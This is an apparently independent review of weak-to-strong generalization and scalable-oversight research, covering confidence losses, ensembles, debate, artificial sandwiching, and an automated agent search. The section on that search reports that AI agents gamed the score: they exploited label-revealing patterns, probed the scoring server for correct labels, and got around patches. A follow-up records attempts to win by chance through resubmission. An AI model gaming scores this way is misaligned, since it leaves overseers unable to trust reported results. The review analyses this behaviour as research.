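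A task with a rare class is another useful test. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless computer commands, most of Canavan and colleagues' methods were poor at ranking harmless commands above malicious ones. The original language tasks can't reveal this weakness because their classes were all balanced.

To show elicitation, a replication also needs a task where the student has no relevant knowledge to elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes one in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. No model could know this preference from pretraining, and the paper's label-free method did no better than guessing. A weak-to-strong version would need an arbitrary rule complicated enough that the supervisor learns it only imperfectly. If the student still beats its supervisor, it must be averaging out label errors or learning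 the rule more easily than the supervisor did. A gain of similar size on an ordinary task would then be weak evidence of elicitation.

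## Testing methods that should improve on the baseline

Students trained with the baseline method copy many of their supervisors' errors, so most proposed improvements either discourage copying or give the student better labels. EleutherAI tested several low-compute methods with Qwen 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B and found little benefit. Other teams report gains from selective labeling, ensembles and debate, though some of those gains shrink or disappear in a fair comparison.

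### The confidence loss

The confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own rounded prediction, which gets the weight α:

L = CE(f(x), (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's predicted probability for item x, f_w(x) is the weak label, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. EleutherAI set the rounding threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions.

The extra loss term helps the student keep its confident answers when they disagree with the labels. Those answers will often be right if pretraining has taught the student the task, but if its early guesses are poor, the term reinforces its mistakes.

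The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. Coin flips would produce 16 or more wins about 1.3% of the time, but a count of wins doesn't reflect their size. A paired t-test on the mean difference gave p = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = .079, which implies that the differences on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse were among the larger ones. Both tests are one-sided, so two-sided versions would roughly double these values. EleutherAI calls the evidence weak. If the true effect and its spread match what EleutherAI measured, an experiment would need about 100 datasets to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

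EleutherAI had reason to expect little improvement because Burns and colleagues' plots show little effect for models about the size of Llama 3 8B. Their large gain came from pairing the smallest supervisor with the largest student. Assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of the parameter count, Llama 3 8B was trained with about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute.

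*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), both from one team at Alibaba, used Qwen-14B as the student, so we can vary the gap while keeping the student fixed. The table gives the student's accuracy with plain training and with the confidence loss. The compute ratios are estimates from EleutherAI's rule.

| Supervisor | Student's compute relative to supervisor's | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
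|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13,000 | 77.9 → 82.2 | 65.9 → 62.2 | 72.0 → 73.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 60 | 88.1 → 89.5 | 80.9 → 82.5 | 81.4 → 81.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 4 | 91.5 → 91.4 | 88.0 → 88.2 | 88.2 → 87.9 |

The loss helps or hurts more when the gap is wider. With Qwen-7B it makes no practical difference, although Lang and colleagues write that it generally gives a modest boost. The drop on BoolQ is hard to interpret. About 62% of the answers in the public BoolQ data are "yes", so unless the researchers balanced the classes, a model that always answered "yes" would have matched the student's 62.2%. The supervisor scored only slightly higher, at 64.9%.

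### Other losses, relabeling and probes

EleutherAI also tried leaving the student's prediction unrounded, which turns the loss into

(1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · H(f(x))

H is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the prediction is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1. This version therefore penalizes uncertainty directly and needs no threshold. A confidence-window loss uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips items on which the student is already confident, so that bad labels can't change those answers. Neither loss was convincingly better than plain training.

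In relabeling, the trained student labels its own training questions, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on those labels. If the first student is more accurate than its supervisor, the new labels are better than the old ones, and a copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. EleutherAI ran two rounds and found no consistent improvement, and Zhou and colleagues found that second students did worse than first students. But Shi and colleagues got a gain when the student relabeled only the questions its supervisor had answered inconsistently. Relabeling may therefore be worthwhile only where the original labels are especially poor.

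The probes were simple classifiers that EleutherAI fitted to the weak labels, using activations from the middle of the untuned Llama model. One was a logistic regression. The other averaged the labels of the 50 training items with the most similar activations. Classifiers this simple should have trouble reproducing a supervisor's more complicated mistakes. EleutherAI used them in three ways:

- to answer the test questions directly
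- to discard the 10% of training items where probe and label disagreed most
- to replace the weak labels before training the student

All three did poorly compared with plain training, though they occasionally beat it on individual datasets. Changing the probes' layer or regularization strength didn't help.

Filtering could not have helped much. If 80% of the labels are correct, discarding 10% of all labels, half of them wrong, raises accuracy among the rest to only 83%. However, Guo and Yang filtered by the supervisor's consistency instead of a probe and saw a gain on HellaSwag.

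### Does plain training already get everything out?

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's latent knowledge of these tasks, which would explain why so many different changes failed. The students still fell short of the ceiling, but a ceiling model can also learn new things from correct labels, so the gap doesn't refute this explanation.

The GPT-2 row of the table is better evidence against it. On SciQ, the student trained on the same weak labels scored 77.9% with plain training and 82.2% with the confidence loss, a difference of 43 questions out of 1,000. The confidence loss added no information to the labels, so plain training must have left some of the student's knowledge unused. Burns and colleagues' finding that students' accuracy often peaks and then declines during training also suggests this.

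These results may differ because EleutherAI used early stopping, while *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* kept the defaults of OpenAI's code, which has none. Early stopping already prevents some of the damage that the confidence loss is meant to prevent. EleutherAI's reading is plausible for a moderate gap between supervisor and student with early stopping, but I would not extend it to a supervisor as weak as GPT-2. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

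### Training selectively on weak labels

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces weak labels on questions that the strong model can probably answer by itself:

1. The strong model answers questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions, and the researchers mark its answers against the key. The model then learns to predict whether it will be right on a given question, a probability called P(IK), for "I know".
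2. Where P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on the strong model's own answer.
3. Elsewhere it trains on the weak label, after a smoothing step that moves the label slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

The method raised Qwen-14B's accuracy over plain training by about 2.5 points on each of SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA when Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor, and by 5.4, 2.8 and 3.1 points when GPT-2 was. It also beat five alternative losses in every comparison, but sometimes by very little. On BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor, its lead over the best alternative was 0.06 points, or about two questions.

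The method also uses correct labels from ARC, which the baselines never see. One of the paper's controls trains the student on the ARC data through a separate output layer but keeps all the weak labels unchanged. This alone achieved 75% of the full method's gain on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Using such labels is reasonable, since real overseers will have correct answers to some questions, but a fair baseline should use them too.

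It is also unclear whether P(IK) measures only whether the model knows the answer, or partly whether the proposed answer is true. The paper prints six examples. The three with high scores pair a question with its correct answer, and the three with low scores propose a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples can't settle this, but comparing scores for right and wrong answers to the same question would.

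The classifier transferred well from ARC to SciQ, with an ROC AUC of 0.89, but scored only 0.64 on the commonsense set Winogrande and 0.48 on the math set GSM8K. Guessing gives 0.5, so the classifier was no better than chance at identifying which of the model's math answers to trust.

### Ensembles of weak supervisors

Combining several supervisors cancels errors they don't share. If three supervisors are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, their majority vote is right on 78%. If they all make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single supervisor.

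Small models trained on the same task seem to share most of their errors. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 copies of GPT-2, each trained on a different random resample of SciQ. A single copy scored 66.1%. If the copies' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 90% of the time, but the ensemble scored 68.9%. Supervision by the ensemble raised accuracy by 1.9 points for a GPT-2 medium student and 1.2 for GPT-2 large, and didn't change it for GPT-2 XL.

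Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, tried to make the supervisors' errors differ. They used AdaBoost, which trains supervisors one after another and gives more weight to the questions that earlier ones got wrong. Each supervisor's vote then has the weight

½ · ln((1 − ε) / ε)

where ε is its weighted error rate. An error rate of 30% gives a weight of 0.42, and 45% gives 0.10. For written answers, they apply a similar scheme to individual tokens, the word pieces that a language model predicts.

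On SciQ with yes-or-no labels, Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of 6.5% across pairs of mostly GPT-2 models, and a PGR above 100% for GPT-2 medium supervising GPT-2 large. Sang and colleagues had tried AdaBoost with GPT-2 on the same dataset and found no benefit. Their ensemble was 0.1 points better than its first member, and all three students got slightly worse. The third supervisor scored only 52%, so it could contribute almost nothing to the ensemble. It is unclear from these two studies whether boosting works on this task or depends on training settings.

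#### Gains at chance level

Agrawal and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of Pythia models on QuaRTz, a set of two-choice questions about cause and effect. Guessing scores 50%, and many of the baselines are close to that. These are averages over three runs for four of the pairs:

| Supervisor and student | Accuracy of weak labels, single → ensemble | Student accuracy, single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
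| 70M, 160M | 49.7 → 49.4 | 51.1 → 51.7 |
| 70M, 2.8B | 49.7 → 49.5 | 50.2 → 51.0 |
| 410M, 2.8B | 55.9 → 55.3 | 55.7 → 59.0 |
| 1.4B, 2.8B | 66.9 → 67.3 | 67.9 → 68.9 |

In the top two rows, the labels are no better than chance with or without the ensemble, so there is no supervision to improve. PGR for the second pair still doubles, from 0.03 to 0.07. A separate table of single runs gives improvements as percentages of the baseline, which makes them look larger. For the first pair, a rise from 50.8% to 52.6% is listed as 3.5%. The difference is 14 of the 784 test questions, about one standard error of a single score.

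The students' average accuracy rose in all 15 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance alone. But the ensemble never changed the accuracy of the weak labels by more than about 0.6 points, so better labels can't explain the gains. For the same 70M model, the number of supervisors in the ensemble ranges from two to five depending on the student, which suggests that the student's results influenced the choice. Agrawal and colleagues write that they chose the number on a validation set. If test scores played any part, picking the best of several similar results would produce small gains like these.

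Their results with newer models are more convincing. With Qwen2.5 3B supervising Qwen2.5 7B on QuaRTz, the ensemble raised the student's accuracy from 85.0% to 88.1%, against a ceiling of 88.8%. The student also trained on the correctly labeled half of the data, so the result isn't comparable with a standard replication. PGR is 0.91 when calculated with the single supervisor's score and 0.81 with the ensemble's, because the first figure includes the supervisor's improvement in the student's gain.

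Agrawal and colleagues reposted the paper in 2025 with a new subtitle, so the two versions count as one study.

### Debate

Lang and colleagues used the strong model to help its supervisor. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for opposite answers to each question over three turns. They then trained Qwen-7B to predict the correct label from the question and the transcript. They did this four times with different transcripts, averaged the four supervisors' predictions, and trained Qwen-14B on the averages. The idea is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so the transcript should contain useful information even though one debater always argues for the wrong answer.

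| Accuracy (%) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, plain training | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, debate with one supervisor | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, debate with four supervisors | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

On the preference data, PGR doubles from 35% to 70%, but every score is within about a point of guessing. Even the model trained on correct labels didn't learn the task. On the other three datasets, the gains are 0.6 to 1.1 points, and the gain on SciQ is 11 questions.

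Debate with a single supervisor added at most 0.2 points, so most of the benefit came from combining four supervisors. Four supervisors that shared one transcript did hardly better than one, which suggests that the variety of transcripts matters. Lang and colleagues didn't test an ensemble without debate, such as one trained on different resamples of the data, so their results can't show whether debate is a better source of variety than methods that need less compute.

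Sang and colleagues found that debate slightly lowered accuracy. On SciQ, an untrained chat version of Qwen-1.8B judged arguments between two copies of Qwen-7B. Its labels were 67.6% accurate without debate and 66.7% accurate after three rounds, and the Qwen-7B student's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. When the strong model instead supplied neutral background knowledge, label accuracy rose to 74.9% and student accuracy to 84.8%.

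The weaker judge may explain the difference. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on their baselines only above a certain level of judge capability. In a later version of the paper, the benefit came mostly from helping judges reject wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues measured judges' verdicts but didn't train students on them, so their results support this explanation only indirectly. Lang and colleagues also fine-tuned their supervisor to use the transcripts, while Sang and colleagues did not.

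### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers usually tune a new method's settings but run the baseline on defaults. The selective method has four settings to tune. Plain training should get the same number of attempts at choosing a learning rate and stopping point, as well as any extra correct labels or computing time that the new method uses. Wen and colleagues' automated search, for instance, started from tuned baselines.

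The datasets used to choose a method's settings can't also provide the evidence that it improves on the baseline. Lang and colleagues compared ensemble sizes and debate lengths by test accuracy on SciQ and the preference data, which are two of the four tasks in their main results. They could have chosen both settings on other datasets and used these four only for the main results.

Testing several pairs of models matters just as much. On SciQ, with Qwen-14B as the student, the confidence loss produced a gain of 4.3 points when GPT-2 was the supervisor and no gain when Qwen-7B was. The pairs should cover narrow and wide gaps between supervisor and student, and on unbalanced data every supervisor should beat the score for always giving the most common answer.

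A modest version would compare two methods on three pairs and six untouched datasets, with three seeds each. That takes 108 student runs, or up to 216 hours if the students have about 4 billion parameters and each run takes two hours. The supervisors and ceilings require additional runs, but both methods can share them. For methods that improve the supervisor, PGR should use the original supervisor's score throughout, and the improved supervisor's accuracy should be reported next to it so that readers can see how much of the gain came from better labels.

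## Automated search for methods on a small testbed

EleutherAI tried a few changes to the baseline by hand and found little benefit. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents, which could try far more ideas. Nine agents raised PGR on a preference dataset from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days. However, one of their methods made no clear difference on a production model. The agents also repeatedly found ways to score well without solving the problem.

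### The testbed and the human baseline

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues wanted a wide gap between the models, a supervisor that does better than chance, and fine-tuning runs that finish in under two hours. Short runs matter more here than in an ordinary replication because run length determines how many ideas an agent can test in a day.

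All three tasks are two-way classifications, and each has a second test set that differs from the training data:

| Task | Question | Training and first test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | Which reply is better? | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math | Is this solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding | Is this program correct? | Easier TACO problems | Harder TACO problems |

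The researchers tried to remove patterns that revealed the labels. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level so that a model couldn't guess the label from the problem's difficulty. The agents still found other patterns in the math and coding data, so the researchers ran the main search only on the preference data and used math and coding to test whether the discovered methods worked elsewhere.

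For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods:

- plain training on the weak labels
- training only on labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the student's own untrained answers
- critic training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23 on the preference data. At eight hours a day, the two people would have put in about 112 hours over seven days, while the agents put in 800. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The baseline is therefore a fair estimate of what the known methods achieve with careful tuning, but not of what two researchers could have discovered with the same number of experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis,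 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "bounded human comparison".

### The search

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace, the code for the baselines, and tools for training models. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the workspaces. An agent could submit predictions an unlimited number of times to a server, which returned a PGR for each submission. The agents shared their findings and code with each other.

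The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They didn't prescribe a workflow. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps had led agents to start full training runs before checking the assumption behind an idea. Agents without a fixed sequence tended to run a small experiment first.

The team reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. A second team of nine, with no starting directions, soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly forms of self-training. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it still reached almost three times the human baseline. That would be a little under 0.7, or roughly 60% of the first team's improvement over that baseline. With only one team in each condition, some of the difference could be luck.

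Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes setting the research direction as the only meaningful role people played. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same claim, but also notes that people chose the problem and created the scoring system. The second team's result suggests that the starting directions helped but were not essential. The agents could not have made measurable progress without the tasks and the score, and people also had to find and remove entries that relied on cheating.

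Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the discovered methods. These five have PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, below the record of 0.97.

#### Correcting the labels before training

One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates which weak labels are wrong and replaces all of them with probabilities. This is the method the researchers later tried at production scale.

1. The untrained student compares each pair of replies, A and B, under several prompt wordings and in both orders. For each version, the method records the margin log p(A) − log p(B), where p is the probability the student gives to each choice. The margins provide a prior π, the student's own estimate of the chance that A is better.
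2. The method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each pair. It uses the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between versions, and whether the student and supervisor agree. From these it predicts t, the chance that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f, the chance that it picks A when B is better. No correct labels are necessary, because the method looks for the settings that make the observed weak labels most probable.
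3. Bayes' rule combines the two sources. If the supervisor picked A, the new label is

P(A is better) = t·π / (t·π + f·(1 − π))

4. The method softens the uncertain labels and trains the student on them.
5. The trained student's predictions then replace the original margins, and the method estimates the supervisor's reliability and the labels again. It runs two of these rounds.

Suppose the supervisor picks A, but the student's prior for A is only 0.2. If t is 0.7 and f is 0.4 for pairs like this one, the new label is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.32), or about 0.30, so the student trains towards B. With a more reliable supervisor, say t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the new label is 0.83, so the student trains towards A.

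The confidence loss also sets the student's prediction against the weak label, but with the same weight for every item in a batch, while this method varies the weight by item. The method depends on the student's prediction favoring one answer. If π is 0.5, the formula reduces to t / (t + f), which is above one half whenever the supervisor is better than chance, so the weak label is never overturned.

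#### Rewarding confident and consistent answers

The method that scored 0.93 relies on the fact that the order in which two replies are presented doesn't change which one is better.

1. The method looks inside the untrained student for a direction in its activations that gives confident and opposite answers when the two replies swap places. This technique, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. The method fits one probe to each layer and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
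2. The probe separates better replies from worse ones but can't tell which side is which. The method picks the orientation that agrees with the supervisor on most pairs.
3. Where probe and supervisor agree, the pair gets a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. Where they disagree, it gets a much lower weight. The method then resamples the training data by weight and trains the student on it for one pass, with every pair in both orders.
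4. An evolution strategy continues the training. It makes small random changes to the student's adapter weights, scores the changed model on 200 unlabeled training pairs, and moves the weights in the direction of the changes that scored well.
5. The whole procedure runs with 16 random seeds. At test time the method averages each student's answers over both orders, discards the most extreme 15% of students at each end, and averages the rest.

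The score in step 4 is the average of

(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

where p is the probability that the reply shown first is better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies swap places. A student that gives A 0.9 in first place and B 0.1 in first place is consistent, and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Under this formula, a student that is confidently and consistently wrong gets the same score as one that is confidently and consistently right, so the first three steps have to steer the student toward correct answers. The supervisor contributes fairly little, since its labels are used only to orient the probe, weight the data and guide one training pass. A PGR of 0.93 therefore reflects mostly what the student could extract from itself. A useful control would be to run the same procedure with labels from an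 even weaker supervisor.

The comparison with the ceiling may also be unfair. Averaging 16 students over both orders usually improves accuracy, whatever labels they were trained on. A fair ceiling would average 16 students trained on correct labels in the same way, and Wen and colleagues don't mention doing this.

#### A simple method with a surprisingly high score

A third method scored 0.68 while adding little to ordinary training. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate. This resembles training on confident labels, one of the four methods the researchers had tuned by hand, none of which scored above 0.23. The second phase may account for the whole difference, but part of it could also come from repeated scoring on the test set.

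It is the best candidate for an independent check on a small budget. Three seeds each for the new method, plain training and the ceiling would require nine runs of the 4B student, or up to 18 hours if each run takes at most two.

### Transfer to other data and a larger model

The record of 0.97 includes preference questions from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which the student never trained on, so the method can't depend only on quirks of the HelpSteer data. But the agents received scores on those questions throughout the search, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set. A preference dataset not used in the search would have been a better test, but they don't report results on one.

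The researchers next applied two of the methods to math and coding. They could retune the settings but not add or remove components. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its supervisor on coding.

Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relied heavily on answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate on code than on math. They don't name the method, but their description would fit the one that corrects labels with Bayes' rule.

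#### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The label-correcting method gained 0.5 points on held-out questions, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical write-up, the method tested was the one that had scored 0.78. The method with the best record on math and coding has no published result at this scale.

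The authors' explanation is that Sonnet 4's margins between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first, and they suspect that a better way of asking would have produced a stronger signal. The method's arithmetic supports this, because a prior near 0.5 leaves the supervisor's choices in place. The failure on coding also fits this explanation, if it used the same method. However, the authors proposed the explanation after seeing the result and did not then try richer ways of asking.

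A narrow gap between baseline and ceiling could also explain the small gain. Wen and colleagues report neither score for this test, so the half-point gain can't be converted to a PGR.

The small testbed may also have favored methods that suit small models. Ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed during the search, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the small models weren't capable enough for them. Agents searching directly on a larger model might have kept those ideas and dropped others. Selection probably matters less. It could have inflated the 0.78, but the effect would have to be very strong to raise a useless method that far above 0.23, unless the gap in accuracy was only a few points.

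I think the paper's explanation is the most likely of these for this method, but one trial on one dataset is weak evidence about the other methods.

### Trusting a high score

The agents exploited patterns in the math and coding data that predicted the correct answer without relying on the supervisor or the student's knowledge. They also used the scoring server to learn about the correct labels, and in some cases obtained the answers in other ways. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches.

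Anthropic states that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. That protects the headline result only from the exploits they noticed.

The usual safeguards did not work well. Methods that exploited patterns in the math and coding data also scored highly on the second test sets, so a test on less familiar questions would not have exposed them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully but still used the same exploits.

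A PGR near 1 can therefore mean that a method works, that it was the luckiest of many attempts, or that it gets the answers in a way that bypasses the supervisor. The best method is credible because it scored 0.94 on math. It came out of a search on preference data, so it can't have been designed around patterns in the math problems. A student could still pick up such patterns during training, but so could the students trained with the hand-tuned methods, and most of those scored around 0.2.

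Anyone running a similar search should keep at least one dataset completely away from the agents, test on it once at the end, and read the winning method's code. Wen and colleagues report that understanding the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, though they expect the methods to become harder to understand if agents optimize only for the score.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use the study as an example of early automation, in which agents optimize a metric and people judge whether the result holds outside the experiment. They are concerned about research where that judgment is systematically unreliable, because optimizing for human approval would then leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. The weak-to-strong search is an easier case because its results can be checked against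 known answers, but the agents still surprised the people who built it.

### Searches on other problems

No outside group appears to have published a replication of the search as of December 2026, although Anthropic has released the code, data and baselines. The closest follow-up, partly by the same researchers, is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviors included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The study tests whether methods from an automated search on small models also work elsewhere, but it doesn't test weak-to-strong generalization because it has no weak supervisor.

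Five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics card. The score on a benchmark was

(trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

This has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score in place of the strong ceiling. The agents optimized the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 53%.

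Chen and colleagues also closed several loopholes in the earlier study. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, a monitoring model read their code before it ran, and the agents could not see one of the benchmarks for each behavior. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. This supports Wen and colleagues' advice to search on several datasets at once, which they had not done in their own search.

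By Anthropic's figures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behavior. They also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven behaviors the researchers had made proposals for. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing a result, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison in the agents' favor.

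Starting agents from a researcher's idea made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. Starting directions did help in the weak-to-strong search, but those were vague and kept nine agents from converging. The researchers' ideas were specific proposals, and all the agents had already read a shared survey of the literature.

Cheating was less of a problem, or at least less successful. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the flagged attempts resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance, and none became a reported method.

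Chen and colleagues also ran a search on a large model, which avoids the need for transfer. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and reached an alignment score of 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from Petri, a tool that tries to provoke bad behavior in simulated conversations. The agent was optimizing this same score, so the 65% has the same weakness as the 0.97.

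Agents have done much worse without a score to optimize. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents handled all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results, with overall ratings of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and spent less than half the budget. A second model repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The result is still consistent with the weak-to-strong study, where people chose the question, the models and the measure of success before the agents began.

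## Sandwiching with a small model in place of the human

Weak-to-strong experiments can be fully automated, which speeds up research, but sandwiching needs a human overseer. While preparing the human experiment on exam questions and stories that he and colleagues later published, Samuel Bowman proposed a shortcut called artificial sandwiching. A second language model replaces the overseer and is limited in some way so that it can't solve the task alone.

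Replacing the human with a small model mostly saves time. Bowman estimates that an experiment with paid participants usually takes several weeks to set up, and that each question takes a person tens of minutes. Testing a new oversight method with models in both roles takes a few hours.

Bowman thought using a small model in place of the human was useful for piloting methods before trying them with people. But if the two models differ only in ability, the small one's best strategy is to ask the large one for the answer and accept it, which would score well without testing oversight. The experimenter therefore has to give the large model some reason to mislead. Debate already does this, because one debater has to argue for a wrong answer. Bowman also suggested having a model that can read only short texts cross-examine an unreliable model that has read a long one.

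One commenter objected that debate leaves out the interesting part of sandwiching, which is teaching the model what a person wants. A multiple-choice question already states the options, so the large model has nothing to learn about the overseer's aims. The commenter proposed giving the small model a hidden goal and checking whether the large model ends up serving it.

Jérémy Scheurer suggested chess instead. A weak player asks for moves from a copy of an expert program that sometimes gives bad ones, chosen either at random or by a model trained to lose subtly. The weak player then trains on the resulting games, and the method succeeds if the player reaches the expert's level. The experimenter can set exactly how unreliable the adviser is. Bowman doubted that learning from a noisy adviser was a problem specific to alignment, and preferred text tasks because methods developed on them could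 be carried over to people.

### The first attempt

Sophia Pung and Gabriel Mukobi built an automated version of the MMLU experiment at a hackathon in 2023. OpenAI's text-curie-001 took the place of the human non-expert. It sent structured questions to the larger text-davinci-003, with instructions meant to elicit honest answers, and then chose an option. Pung and Mukobi compared two oversight techniques on 163 questions. Both models were inexpensive, but their weights aren't public, so nobody can download them to rerun the experiment.

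The result was negative. Gabriel Recchia, who helped judge the hackathon, still thought the approach was promising and suggested trying other prompts, adding arguments for and against each option, and fine-tuning the overseer on transcripts from the human experiment. Ruiqi Zhong, another judge, suggested using a more capable overseer, trained only to imitate a human overseer.

A negative result from this design is weak evidence about the techniques. If two techniques lead to different verdicts on a fifth of 163 questions, their accuracy must differ by about 10 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is as large as the entire gain people achieved over the model on MMLU. Scoring was also a problem because the answer letter was sometimes missing from the five most likely next tokens. Recchia suggested ending the prompt with an opening bracket,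 so that a letter is the natural continuation.

### Debates with model judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested the idea at a much larger scale in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each and about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models, including the open Gemma 7B, judged. Every question had one right and one wrong option.

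The judge answered under several conditions:

- **Alone**, with no help.
- **Debate**, after two copies of the strong model had argued for opposite answers over three rounds.
- **Consultancy**, after questioning a single copy that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

On some tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. On others, called closed tasks, everyone had the same information and the debaters' only advantage was ability. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with the judge answering alone, the results were less encouraging:

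| Judge | Debate vs. alone, hidden article | Debate vs. alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = .10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself on the closed tasks, so that row has no gap in ability. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to use the arguments, which would be a problem for anyone planning to use a small open model as the overseer. The two judges in between give the fairest test, and their results show little or no benefit.

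Several adjustments that a replicator might try first had little effect. More rounds, example debates in the prompt, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step either did nothing or lowered accuracy. Judges often favored an answer because of its position, but randomizing the order dealt with that.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a setup in which the strong model argues for its own answer, as it did in the human experiment. A judge that saw only one consultant's argument tended to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

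### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare these methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the strong model, chose to argue for the correct answer on over 90% of a sample of grade-school math problems, so a judge that accepted every claim the model made would be right over 90% of the time without overseeing anything.

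Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

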